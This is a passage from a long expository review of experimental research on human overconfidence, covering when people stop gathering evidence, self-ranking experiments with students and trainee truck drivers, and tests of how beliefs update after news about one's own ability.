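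The same thing may happen with samples that people generate in their heads. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2019), in *Why Decisions Bias Perception*, briefly showed 24 people displays of 21 to 30 dots. Participants first said whether there were more than 25 dots and then, on some trials, estimated the number. Their estimates averaged less than 25 when there were 25 dots and more than 26 when there were 26.

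Zhu and colleagues suggest that people imagine possible numbers one at a time until enough of them fall on the same side of the line, then average those numbers to make their estimate. Alternatively, people might stick to their first answer and consider only the numbers that agree with it. To compare these theories, the experimenters sometimes asked participants to spread 100 tokens over the possible numbers. People who considered only numbers that agreed with their answer should put no tokens on the other side of the line, while the sampling theory predicts a few there. Zhu and colleagues conclude that sampling explains the results best, but nobody can observe the imagined numbers directly.

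### Stopping when one happens to feel sure

The proof assumes that people calculate their confidence exactly, but they have only a rough sense of how sure they are. If they stop searching once they feel sure enough, they will tend to stop when that feeling is stronger than the evidence justifies.

Descamps et al. (2021) mention a doctor who can request new tests before making a diagnosis. Suppose such a doctor wants to be 90% sure before she diagnoses a patient. For one group of patients, the evidence supports a confidence of exactly 80%, and the remaining tests would add nothing. Each time she asks herself how sure she is, she is equally likely to answer 70%, 80% or 90%.

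If a doctor asked herself once per patient how sure she was of her diagnosis, her confidence would average 80%, the correct figure. But if she asks after every test and stops as soon as she feels 90% sure, she will stop after the first test in a third of cases and by the third test in 70% of them. Her estimates err too low as often as too high, but she stops only when they are too high. As a result, she reports 90% confidence in every diagnosis she makes, but only 80% of them are right.

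This gap arises because she reports the same feeling that made her stop. Stopping at the wrong moment wouldn't cause it alone, because her random feelings, like hunger, have nothing to do with whether the diagnosis is correct. If she waited and asked herself again, her answers would average 80%. A researcher could therefore ask people for their confidence a second time, without giving them new evidence, and see whether it falls.

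If the doctor knew how much her feelings varied, she could also correct the error herself by discounting the feeling that made her want to stop. Failing to do so is a mistake in judgment, though a subtler one than overestimating her tests.

### How overconfidence changes when people stop

Overconfidence can determine when people stop looking for evidence. *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning* (Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2024) models someone who has to guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Evidence arrives continuously, and she pays for every moment she watches it. The paper measures her overconfidence by comparing how precise she thinks the evidence is with how precise it really is.

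An example calculated from the paper's formulas shows how the model's three effects combine. Suppose a rational person would search for 100 minutes on average and stop when she was 87% sure. Another person faces the same costs and rewards but thinks the evidence is twice as precise as it is.

She thinks each minute of searching gives her more information than it does, so she sets a higher target and searches until she is 94% sure. Fernandez and colleagues call this the *cost effect*. If she read the evidence correctly, she would need 172 minutes on average to reach this target.

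But she also thinks she needs only half as much evidence to reach any given level of confidence. Because of this *oversaturation effect*, she expects to finish in 86 minutes.

She actually finishes in 58. The evidence fluctuates more than she expects, and she mistakes the fluctuations for strong signals, which is the *oversensitivity effect*. A chance run of evidence in either direction soon convinces her that she has the answer. She stops at 94% confidence and is right 79% of the time.

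Fernandez and colleagues prove that, in their main model, people who are free to stop when they like become less accurate as their overconfidence grows. If people have to decide in advance how long to search, the fluctuations can't tempt them to stop early. A little overconfidence can then improve their accuracy by making them willing to search for longer. With the same search costs as before, the model gives these figures:

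| How precise people think the evidence is | Confidence when free to stop | Accuracy when free to stop | Accuracy when they fix the time in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| Twice the true precision | 94% | 79% | 78% |
| Three times the true precision | 96% | 74% | 77% |

A rational person does much better if she can respond to the evidence as it arrives, but a very overconfident person does better if she commits herself beforehand. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that this could justify fixing a timetable for a court hearing before it begins, if judges tend to be overconfident.

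In the model, a short search can therefore be a symptom of overconfidence. It could also mean that the person had less time, but a rational person in a hurry would stop at a lower confidence, and that confidence would match how often they are right.

These results assume that a person never learns how noisy her evidence is, however much of it she sees. Fernandez and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that overconfident people refuse to acknowledge their overconfidence. In their model, someone willing to learn could discover the true precision of her evidence almost immediately, and would then behave like a rational person whenever she was free to stop.

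The results also change when one option looks better from the start. Overconfidence can then make people search too much, as in the earlier example of a job that pays $3,000 more to someone in the top half and $1,000 less to anyone else. If tests are right only 60% of the time, they aren't worth $55 each, and a person who knew this would take the job immediately and expect to gain $1,000. Someone who thinks the tests are right two times in three takes almost three of them on average, which costs about $161. The tests improve her decision slightly, raising her expected gain from the job to $1,023, but paying for them reduces that to $862.

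## Experiments that test self-rankings against a rational population

Svenson's drivers didn't say how sure they were of their rankings and had nothing to gain from accuracy, so only their most extreme answers could be evidence of overconfidence. Later experimenters paid people for accurate answers, asked questions that revealed how sure people were, and compared the answers with people's actual ranks.

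### Betting on one's own rank

Benoît and colleagues inferred people's confidence from the bets they chose. Their first experiment analysed 129 people, recruited through Carnegie Mellon University, who were about to take an easy quiz of 20 logic and maths puzzles. After seeing sample questions, each person could bet on her own rank or draw a poker chip from a bag with known odds. Either way, the prize was $10. They made three such choices:

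| Bet on own rank | Alternative | Share who bet on themselves | Limit for a rational population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% lottery | 74% | Almost 100% |
| Top 30% | 50% lottery | 52% | 60% |
| Top half | 60% lottery | 64% | 83% |

A participant who cares only about winning the money will turn down a 60% lottery only if she thinks she has at least a 60% chance of ranking above the median. Of those who chose to bet on their own rank over a 50% lottery, 22% switched to the lottery when its odds rose to 60%. Those who switched therefore weren't very sure of being above the median, which fits Benoît and Dubra's assumption that people are uncertain about their own ability.

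All three shares were within the limits. But the experimenters also had everyone's scores, so they could apply a stricter test. If everyone who bets on finishing in the top 30% has good reason to think her chance is at least 50%, at least half of them should succeed. More generally, suppose a share x of the population claim at least a probability q of being in some top group, and a share z make that claim and do belong there. A rational population must satisfy

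z ≥ qx

Of the 67 people who bet on finishing in the top 30%, only 22 (33%) did. Benoît and colleagues calculate that a rational population would do this badly less than 1% of the time. On the third bet, 55% of the people who should have had at least a 60% chance of finishing in the top half did so, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance.

The 33% is very low, because the people who bet on themselves were barely more likely to finish in the top 30% than participants overall, 30% of whom did. One reason may be that the quiz was too easy to separate good participants from very good ones. There were 39 places in the top 30%. Twenty-one people got every question right and another 33 got 19 right, so the analysis had to treat the remaining 18 places as assigned at random among those 33. A very able person could lose her place through one careless mistake. But participants had seen representative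 questions, so they could have anticipated this and been more reluctant to bet on such a high rank.

Participants bet on their rank among previous test-takers, but the analysis ranks them against one another. If the previous test-takers were weaker, some bets that look bad may have been sound.

The experiment also tested whether wanting to be intelligent makes people more confident. Some participants, chosen at random, read that they were about to take an intelligence test and that intelligent people tend to earn more and live longer. They were no more willing to bet on themselves than the other participants, and they scored lower, averaging 16.6 compared with 18.

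### Stating a probability of finishing in the top half

In their second experiment, Benoît and colleagues asked 74 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates how likely they were to finish in the top half on a similar quiz. To encourage honest answers, they tied the payment to a random number drawn by a computer. If a student's stated probability was higher than that number, she won $10 for finishing in the top half. Otherwise, she entered a lottery that paid $10 with the probability drawn.

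If she thinks her chance is 60%, she does best by saying 60%. If she says 80% and the computer draws 70%, she has to rely on her rank when the lottery offered better odds. If she says 40% and the computer draws 50%, she gets the lottery when her rank offered better odds.

The students' answers averaged 67%. In a rational population they should average 50%, or just under 52% if the students rounded up, since they could choose only even numbers. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

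The stated probabilities also show how weak the limits are on their own. Twenty-six of the students (35%) gave themselves at least an 80% chance of finishing in the top half, which is below the limit of 62%. But only 15 of those 26 finished in the top half, when at least 21 should have.

Before giving their probabilities, the students had taken a practice quiz with five questions. Almost all of them got at least three right:

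| Practice score | Students | Average stated probability | Finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

Students with perfect practice scores were, on average, as confident as they should have been. Those who got three or four questions right were almost as confident, and so were overconfident by about 30 points. They seem not to have treated a missed question as bad news.

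Someone who scores four out of five on an easy quiz might reasonably think she did better than most if she doesn't realise that many of the others got five. This is Moore and Healy's explanation of overplacement. Benoît and colleagues tried to rule it out by telling participants how earlier groups had scored. In the first experiment, only half the participants saw a chart of earlier scores, and seeing it had no effect on their bets.

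They also acknowledge that people might have misunderstood what the quiz measured. Suppose a quiz claims to test logical reasoning, but is marked so poorly that the scores are arbitrary. People who are good at logic will expect to do well, and fewer of them will than expected, even though they haven't overrated their logic. As in Swift's example, such shared errors should balance out only over many quizzes.

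### People who care about more than money

The bets reveal people's beliefs only if they care about nothing but the prize. Benoît and colleagues point out that people may like to bet on themselves because it gives them a sense of control or makes them look good.

Participants could act on this preference at little cost, especially in the second experiment. A participant in the first experiment who thought she had a 30% chance of finishing in the top half would lose $3 on average by betting on herself instead of taking the 60% lottery. In the second, overstating her chance by 30 points would cost her less than 54 cents. The exaggeration affects her only when the computer's number falls between her real belief and the one she reports, and even then the odds she gives up are usually only slightly better.

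The two experiments produced similar results despite this difference. In the first, 74% of participants preferred betting on their rank to a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. In the second, 73% reported a probability above 50%. Benoît and colleagues take this as limited evidence that the second method didn't exaggerate confidence relative to the first, but a liking for control could have affected both experiments.

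Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) later developed a method that reduces the appeal of control. They estimate that under the method used with the 74 students, people report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true beliefs. Motives other than money accounted for at least 68% of what researchers would normally measure as overconfidence.

If the students exaggerated by the same proportion, their average of 67% would correspond to a true belief of about 57%, which is still too high but removes most of the excess. The result for bets on the top 30% also becomes less clear. Someone who inflates her chances by 18% would prefer betting on her own rank to a 50% lottery whenever she thought her chance was above 42%. If the 67 people who made that bet each had a 42% chance, 22 or fewer of them would succeed about 7% of the time. These calculations are rough because they apply an average from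 one experiment to people in two others, but they suggest that much of the apparent overplacement could come from how people like to bet.

### Asking for a probability at every rank

Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, divided the population into equal groups, from the least to the most able, and asked each participant for the probability that she belonged to each one, rather than making her choose between her own ability and a lottery. In a rational population, the average probability given for each group should equal the group's true share, which is 10% if there are ten groups.

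Their first experiment used answers from 64 business students at the University of Mannheim. The students rated themselves in six domains, some divided into tenths and others into quarters. They also gave a single ranking, as in a traditional study:

| Domain | Ranked themselves above the median | Average probability of being above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as a student | 78% | 69% |
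| Choosing investments | 54% | 50% |
| Sense of humour | 96% | 81% |
| Getting along with others | 84% | 81% |
| Programming | 32% | 36% |
| Risk of a heart attack before 40 | 25% | 31% |

For humour, 60% of the students who gave a single ranking placed themselves in the top 30%. This is exactly Benoît and Dubra's limit, so the rankings don't prove overconfidence. But an average probability of 81% is far above the 50% that a rational population would give.

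The programming result is too low, so the students didn't simply rate themselves well at everything. Failing the test doesn't always mean overplacement, either. A statistical test rejected the rational pattern even for investing, where the average probability of being above the median was exactly 50%. The students must have spread their probabilities unevenly between the quarters within each half.

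People may also value different things in humour. If each student judges humour by her own standard, Santos-Pinto and Sobel's model could explain an average well above 50%. And the students had no financial reason to answer carefully.

Merkle and Weber addressed both problems in a second experiment with 50 students, two of whom they excluded for repeatedly giving probabilities that didn't add up to one. Participants first took tests of intelligence, memory, creativity and general knowledge, then stated the probability that they ranked in each tenth. The payment rule, which works like the Brier score, gave them the highest expected payment for reporting their true beliefs. A risk-averse participant would do better to spread her probabilities more evenly than she believed, which would make overplacement harder to detect.

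The students thought they were most likely to be in the sixth to ninth deciles from the bottom, although few expected to be at the very top. Merkle and Weber find considerable overplacement, especially among the least skilled, and conclude that the better-than-average effect reflects a psychological bias. Benoît and colleagues are more cautious. They note that the payment rule isn't intuitive and that the published article doesn't give its exact formula, so they couldn't calculate how much it cost students to exaggerate.

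The result for the least skilled is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because sorting people by scores they didn't yet know creates the same illusion of miscalibration as sorting questions by hidden difficulty. The practice quiz in Benoît and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence, because the students had just finished it and must have had some idea of how it went.

*Investor Beliefs and Actions* (Christoph Merkle, 2011), the dissertation that includes this study, gives a different reason to doubt the rational explanation. In the example with 150 drivers, 60% rank themselves above the median after one period of driving. But if they drive for a second period with the same accident risks, only 47% still have good reason to think they are highly skilled. After ten periods, their beliefs almost match their real skill. The rational explanation therefore works best when people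 receive little feedback, or when the feedback is mainly rare bad news. Merkle accepts that this reasonably describes driving, but not every skill.

### Trainee truck drivers who chose the wrong fifth

The largest of these studies is *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010). At a driving school in the American Midwest, 1,063 trainee truck drivers took a numeracy test, and 1,016 of them also took the main IQ test. They took the tests in groups of 20 to 30. Before and after each test, they predicted which fifth of their group they would finish in, and a correct prediction won $2. By then they had known one another for more than a week, so they had some idea of the competition.

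To maximise her chance of winning $2, a trainee should name the fifth she thinks she is most likely to be in. With five options, her probability of being in it could be only slightly above 20%, so almost everyone in a rational population could name the top fifth. Counting how many trainees did so therefore can't reveal overplacement.

Burks and colleagues therefore derived a condition that compares trainees' answers with their scores. Everyone who says "middle fifth" thinks she is more likely to belong there than in any other fifth. If these beliefs are correct, the people who say "middle" must include more members of the middle fifth than of any other. The same has to hold for each answer. If q(j, k) is the proportion of people truly in fifth j who say they are in fifth k, then

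q(k, k) ≥ q(j, k) for every j

The trainees' answers failed this condition on both tests. The table shows the results for one test and omits the bottom two fifths, which almost nobody chose.

| True fifth | Said middle | Said fourth | Said top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | 27% | 62% |
| Fourth | 9% | 30% | 59% |
| Middle | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| Second | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Bottom | 40% | 38% | 18% |

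In each column, the highest figure should be in the row with the same name. The trainees who chose the top fifth pass this test, because people who belonged there were the most likely to choose it. Those who chose the middle fifth fail it, since about 38% of them belonged in the bottom fifth and only 17% in the middle. The clearest evidence against rationality therefore comes from poor performers who thought they were average, even though more people claimed to be at the top.

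Chance could have produced some violations, so Burks and colleagues found the rational pattern that best fitted the data and simulated 100,000 samples from it. The simulated samples fitted as badly as the real data only 0.5% of the time for one test and 0.1% for the other.

The stakes were small here too. If the people who said "middle" had all said "bottom", their chance of winning the $2 would have risen from 17% to 38%, an average gain of about 42 cents each. But every option was a bet on their own performance, so they would need some reason other than a liking for control to prefer a flattering answer.

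### Whether confident people avoid learning their rank

After the second guess on each test, Burks and colleagues asked most of the trainees whether they wanted to learn their exact score and true fifth when they collected their pay. This tested Köszegi's explanation, in which people who think well of themselves stop looking for evidence so that they can keep that opinion. In the simplest version of this explanation, confident trainees should be less willing to learn their rank.

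Among trainees with similar scores, those who ranked themselves one quintile higher were 3 percentage points more likely to ask for their IQ result and 6 points more likely to ask for their numeracy result. Confidence about numeracy didn't predict whether trainees asked for their IQ result, and neither did confidence before the IQ test, once the experimenters controlled for confidence after it. Trainees' scores made almost no difference to whether they asked.

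This is evidence against the idea that most people overrate themselves because good news makes them afraid to learn more. If the trainees behave the same way outside the experiment, confident people will collect more feedback than doubtful ones. Burks and colleagues recognise that this makes overplacement harder to explain, because the people most likely to be overconfident are also the most willing to be corrected.

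However, another version of Köszegi's motive could produce the same pattern. Suppose people are curious about their scores but want to believe they are at least average. Someone who is 60% sure of this has a 40% chance of disappointment if she asks for her score, while someone who is 90% sure has only a 10% chance. Curiosity could then outweigh the fear of disappointment for the second person but not for the first. Almost all the trainees placed themselves in the middle fifth or higher, so most of them may already have had a good opinion of themselves that they wanted to protect. To test this version, researchers would need to know what standard each person cares about and how sure she is of meeting it.

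The result bears much less on Zabojnik's explanation, in which people stop testing themselves because more tests would take time away from productive work. The trainees could learn their rank just by saying yes, and knowing it had no practical use, because the experimenters had already recorded their guesses and the employer wouldn't see anyone's individual results. People who seek information only to make better decisions, and stop only to save time, therefore had no reason to accept or refuse. The two-threshold example, where people stop when more tests aren't worth taking, doesn't predict whether they will accept useless information that takes no time to get.

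### Three assumptions tested together

Burks and colleagues say their result rejects the joint assumption that people share a correct prior, update by Bayes' rule and report truthfully.

A trainee in the bottom fifth might say "middle" because she began with too high an opinion of herself and has had little feedback since. She might have had plenty of feedback but dismissed the bad news. Or she might know that she is probably near the bottom and not want to say so. The experimenter would record the same answer in each case, but only dismissing the bad news is an error in updating.

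Burks and colleagues think the main cause is *social signalling*, in which people rate themselves highly to influence what others think of them. In their account, some people care more than others about seeming clever, and will risk embarrassment or a lost payment to seem so. Listeners know that some speakers exaggerate, but they still learn something from a confident statement because other speakers are honest. Exaggerating therefore remains worthwhile.

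They tested this with a personality questionnaire that included a scale for *social potency*, the desire to dominate or influence others. Of the trainees who scored above the median on that scale, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of those below it. In both groups, 20% actually scored in the top fifth. Trainees who were more sensitive to stress placed themselves lower, perhaps because they worried more about being wrong in front of others. Wanting to be close to other people made no clear difference, so the pattern seems to involve status rather than sociability.

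Social potency didn't predict who asked for their results, so it's less likely that dominant people were more confident just because they wanted more feedback. But they could still have received different feedback throughout their lives. People may defer to someone who acts confidently, and that person may take this as evidence of their ability. The personality results show who makes higher claims, but can't establish that they are trying to impress anyone.

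It is also unclear whom the trainees would have been trying to impress, since they had been told that their employer wouldn't see their answers. They might have wanted to look good to the researchers or to the other trainees, or they might have been repeating a habit from ordinary life, where seeming clever is often useful. Burks and colleagues say that their data can't separate people who lie about their ability from those who have convinced themselves. This is an important gap for measuring overconfidence, because people who lie have accurate beliefs even though their stated confidence is misleading, and only those who have convinced themselves are wrong about their ability.

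### Studies that find little or no overplacement

However, Benoît and colleagues count two earlier studies that used a proper test and found no general overplacement, one by Clark and Friesen and the other by Moore and Healy. *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance* reports five more experiments, covering easy and hard tasks, that found no overconfidence in how people placed themselves.

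Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since rankings that are too high on easy tasks can cancel out rankings that are too low on hard ones. Benoît and colleagues used two easy quizzes, and they advertised the first in a way they expected to attract confident people. Their results show that people can overplace themselves, but do not reliably show how common this is. Benoît and colleagues say that "the jury is still out" on that question.

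In *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, Cheung and Johnstone (2017) had 120 people in Sydney add up numbers against the clock. After a trial round, participants decided how to invest what they would earn in a second round. One account always returned the amount invested. The other could triple the money if they finished in the top half of a group of four, but could lose all of it if they didn't. A separate set of investments, whose returns depended only on chance, measured how willing each person was to take risks. From the two sets of choices, Cheung and Johnstone could infer how likely each person thought she was to finish in the top half, without asking her to state a probability.

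Before participants made the investments that depended on rank, a third of them learned only their own score in the trial round. Another third also learned their rank among the roughly 20 people in the session, and the rest learned both of these and their rank within their group of four. Only the participants who learned just their score were overconfident on average. In each of the other two conditions, some people were still overconfident and others underconfident, but these errors roughly balanced.

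When the experimenters clearly told participants where they stood, most of the overplacement disappeared. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small bias. But the result is consistent with the behaviour of the students with middling practice scores, who knew roughly how they had done but may not have realised how many others had done better. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that people always find a way to dismiss bad news about themselves.

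## Tests that record the search as well as the final confidence

When a trainee driver in the bottom fifth of her group said she was in the middle, Burks and colleagues couldn't tell whether she had started with too high an opinion of herself or had since dismissed bad news. A record of her confidence after each result would have helped. If she started too high but read her results correctly, she would adjust her confidence by the right amount after each one. If she dismissed bad news, her confidence would rise after a good result but hardly fall after a bad one.

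We can't tell this from her final confidence, because very different searches can end at the same number. In the two-threshold example, people test their ability until their confidence that they are in the top half rises to 2/3 or falls to 1/9. One person passes her first test and stops at 2/3. Another fails once, passes twice and also stops at 2/3. A third, who was 2/3 sure from the start and ignores every result, also reports 2/3.

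Recording each decision to continue also helps the experimenter judge whether the next test was worth doing. This requires knowing what the person gave up for each test and what they stood to gain. An ordinary set of confidence ratings and right or wrong answers includes neither.

### How far people move after news about themselves

In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2011), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues tracked students' beliefs as they received news about their own ability. The students took a four-minute IQ quiz online and gave the probability that they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four signals, one at a time, that placed her in the top or bottom half, and gave a new probability after each one. The signals were right 75% of the time. The instructions explained that each signal was equally likely to come from Wise Bob, a robot that always tells the truth, or Joke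 Bob, a robot that answers at random.

Because the experimenters had set the reliability of the signals, they knew how far each belief should move. A "top" signal should triple a student's odds of being in the top half, and a "bottom" signal should divide them by three. The students responded much less, multiplying their odds by an estimated factor of about 1.5 after good news and dividing them by about 1.4 after bad news. At those rates, a student who was 50% sure would move to 60% or 42%, instead of 75% or 25%.

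So the students responded too little to all news, which psychologists call *conservatism*, and less to bad news than to good. The second error is visible without a statistical model. Two good signals and two bad ones should cancel out, but the 224 students who received that combination became 4.8 points more confident on average.

Conservatism can preserve overconfidence that people start with. For example, if a student in the bottom half begins 65% sure that she is in the top half and then receives one good signal and three bad ones, her confidence should fall to 17%. If she updated at the students' average rates, it would fall only to 51%.

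A student who thought the signals were right 60% of the time would also multiply or divide her odds by 1.5. Conservatism might therefore come from misunderstanding how accurate the signals were, although that wouldn't explain the weaker response to bad news. Möbius and colleagues argue against this explanation because students with high quiz scores were just as conservative as the others. Also, when some of the students came back a month later and received the same kind of signals about a robot's ability, they responded about twice as strongly.

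The robot comparison is fragile. It rests on 160 changes of belief, or about 20 people making four in each task, and the difference disappears when the analysis includes everyone who returned and saw matching signals, even those who had moved in the wrong direction. The main results hold up better. They exclude the 25% of participants who moved the wrong way at least once and the 13% who never moved. When these people are included, the responses are weaker but still lopsided.

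The students reported their beliefs by choosing between a bet on themselves and a lottery. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* lists the experiment among studies whose method may overstate what people believe. A constant exaggeration would raise all of a student's answers, but it wouldn't make the student's stated confidence rise overall after two good signals and two bad ones.

Later research gives some support to the idea that people protect their self-image when they update. *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, an experiment in the dissertation *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, found that people updated optimistically about their rank when they didn't expect to learn it soon, and neutrally when they did. But some of the conservatism probably has nothing to do with self-image. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference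 from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. The same person could therefore treat a signal that is 75% accurate as if it were 60% accurate, and one that is 60% accurate as if it were about 67% accurate.

These errors carry over into decisions. In the published version of the study, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) report that changing people's beliefs changed whether they entered a competition, and that the effect was about the same for people with larger and smaller biases. People who misread their results apparently don't correct for it when they act.

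### What people pay to learn, or not to learn

After the last signal, the students bid for $2 alone and for $2 plus the news of which half they were in. The difference between the two bids, which measures how much they valued the news, averaged 16.5 cents. They valued learning their exact rank at 40 cents. About 9% of them bid less when the money came with the news, so they were in effect willing to pay not to hear it.

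Someone who wants information only to make better decisions would never bid a negative amount for it. Some of the negative bids may have been mistakes, but the students who made one for the first kind of news tended to make one for the second as well.

Less confident students were more likely to avoid the news. This agrees with the truck drivers' requests for their results and goes against the simplest version of Köszegi's theory, in which confident people are the ones who stop looking. The effect is small. Raising a student's confidence from 50% to 73% makes her 2 or 3 percentage points less likely to avoid the news.

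### Whether people stop at the best point

Unlike the students in that experiment, the 162 Australian students in *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) could choose how many signals to see. Their task had nothing to do with their ability. One urn held six white balls and four black, and the other held four white and six black. The computer picked an urn and showed a ball from it every two seconds, replacing each ball before drawing the next. Students stopped whenever they liked and won $20 for naming the right urn. They each played 80 rounds and received the payoff from one, chosen at random.

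Each ball cost some students 10 cents, others 50 cents and the rest $1. A student who cares only about money should watch until one colour has a large enough lead, and Descamps and colleagues worked out the best lead for each price. The other two columns follow from it:

| Cost of a ball | Best lead | Chance of naming the right urn | Average number of balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5 | 88% | 19 |
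| $0.50 | 2 | 69% | 4 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 60% | 1 |

The table shows that a person's final confidence tells us little about whether she stopped at the right time. Stopping at 60% is exactly right if each ball costs $1, but much too early if each costs 10 cents.

The students watched too many balls when balls were expensive and too few when they were cheap. These mistakes cost them between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. With practice, they came close to the best rule when balls were expensive. Bouhlel and colleagues (2019) also found too much searching at high cost and too little at low cost.

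In the published version, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) attribute the pattern to random errors in people's judgment of whether to continue. When one ball is enough, a student has almost no chance to stop too soon but many chances to go on too long. When the best plan takes 19 balls on average, she has many chances to stop too soon by mistake.

Students may also have stopped early when balls were cheap because they valued their time. Waiting for a lead of five rather than four takes about six more balls, or 12 seconds. It raises the expected payoff of a round by 39 cents, but only one round in 80 counted, so the extra wait was worth about half a cent, or roughly $1.50 an hour. If finishing early meant leaving early, a student who valued her time at more than that was right to stop sooner. The value of time can't explain why other students watched too many expensive balls, since it should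 have made them stop sooner too.

Even when the costs are fully known, the best stopping point depends on what a person wants. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies someone who dislikes not knowing the relevant probabilities and guards against the worst case. She tends to search longer than a Bayesian would when she is moderately unsure, and may stop earlier when she is very unsure. The students in the urn task knew the probabilities, so this aversion should matter less there than in ordinary life.

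### Going on as the task gets harder

Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015), in the CIRANO working paper *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, recorded both confidence and decisions to continue. In Paris and Montreal, 410 people solved anagrams in a game of double or quits. Anyone who passed a long, fairly easy training level could take €10 and leave, or try a harder middle level that paid €14 for passing and €4 for failing. Those who passed the middle level could try a high level, which paid €26 for passing and €11 for failing. Participants stated their chances of passing all three levels before, during and after the training.

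Participants were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. They noticed differences in difficulty only when these were very large. Levy-Garboua and colleagues conclude that people learned to be overconfident faster than they learned their own ability.

Because the payoffs are known, we can also ask whether people were right to go on. The table covers those who passed the training level, sorted by how quickly they had solved anagrams in the first four rounds. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages:

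| Early speed | Went on to the middle level | Share of those who passed it | Average winnings of those who went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest third | 91% | 47% | about €12 |
| Middle third | 81% | 24% | about €8 |
| Slowest third | 54% | 9% | about €5 |

All of them could have left with €10, so going on paid off only for the fastest third. The middle third would have lost money on average even if everyone who passed the middle level had gone on to win the top prize. The calculation leaves out the extra work (up to 24 minutes at each of the two levels), which would make going on look worse, and any enjoyment of the game, which would make it look better.

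Some of these people may have reasoned well from misleading experience. They had practised only on easy anagrams, and everyone then faced one of two increases in difficulty, so they could all have been surprised together, like the readers in Swift's example. This explanation is weaker for the slowest third, who had already seen over nine rounds how slow they were. To separate bad luck with the task from bad judgment, an experimenter would need to vary the difficulty much more, and sometimes make the later levels easier than people expected.

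### Comparing how far beliefs move with how much people learn

In the urn and signal experiments, the experimenters knew how reliable each piece of evidence was, but outside the laboratory this may be unknown. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that requires only the sequence of a person's beliefs.

Someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be learning something. Let p be her belief before a piece of evidence and p′ her belief after it. Her *movement* is the squared change, (p′ − p)², summed over the search. Her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when she is certain. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

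The reason is a piece of algebra:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

A Bayesian can't expect the next piece of evidence to move her belief in a particular direction, so p − p′ averages zero whatever p is, and therefore the right-hand side does too. This is true at every step, so the equality holds for any stopping rule that uses only evidence she has already taken into account. Stopping preserves calibration under the same condition.

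Individual searches can still look very different. Here are three from the two-threshold example:

| Results | Beliefs | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50%, 67% | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Fail, pass, pass | 50%, 33%, 50%, 67% | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Fail, fail, fail | 50%, 33%, 20%, 11% | 0.053 | 0.151 |

Averaged over everyone, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.065. If the tests are right only 60% of the time but people still treat them as right two times in three, movement rises to 0.069 and the fall in uncertainty drops to 0.061. Their beliefs swing back and forth too much for what they learn, because they treat the test results as stronger evidence than they are.

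The test also detects the opposite mistake, underreacting to evidence. If a student who starts at 50% treats four 75% signals as 60% signals, her expected movement is 0.034, while her uncertainty is expected to fall by 0.053. She ends up more certain than such small changes of mind can justify, though still less certain than her evidence warrants.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, and people who revised their beliefs too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on a sports betting exchange nearly passed the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

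The test has three limitations. At a belief of 50%, the term 2p − 1 is zero, so the first step away from 50% always passes, even if the person has badly misread her evidence. A person who never looks at some of the evidence can also pass. And since the test measures whether beliefs are pulled towards or away from 50%, it isn't well suited to detecting a steady drift towards one conclusion, such as the flattering belief in Möbius and colleagues' findings.

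If the researcher eventually learns the truth, she can remove part of the first blind spot by adding the truth as a last step, at 100% or 0%. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 67% after a test that is right 60% of the time passes at first. With the truth added, their expected movement is 0.272, which is more than the 0.25 by which uncertainty can fall.

Careless reporting also raises movement, because random slips change the stated confidence without adding knowledge. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a person whose reports of a 50% belief mostly fall within a 20-point range, and her movement came out about 8% too high. In the two-threshold example, misreading the tests makes movement 12% too high, so careless reporting and misreading could be hard to tell apart. The test also needs a large sample. With 300 people, it would detect that misreading only about half the time.

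### A design that separates the explanations

None of these studies combines a full record of beliefs, known costs and a free choice of when to stop with a comparison group that can't choose. An experiment with all four could separate errors in confidence from errors in deciding when to stop. It could use the earlier job example at a hundredth of the stakes. A participant can accept a bet that pays $30 if she is in the top half for some ability and costs her $10 if she isn't. Before deciding, she can take tests of that ability at 55 cents each. She states how likely she thinks she is to be in the top half, both at the start and after every test.

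The experimenter gives some participants a randomly chosen number of tests, which can be zero, and lets the others stop when they like. Because the first group doesn't choose when to stop, its beliefs show whether people start with the wrong prior or misread the tests. If people start out 67% sure on average that they are in the top half, their prior is 17 points too high, since only half of them are. After three tests that are right two times in three, and that they read correctly, the gap shrinks to about 12 points. If people instead start at 50% but treat tests that are right 60% of the time as right two times in three, there is no gap at first. After three passes in a row, they say 89% when they should say 77%.

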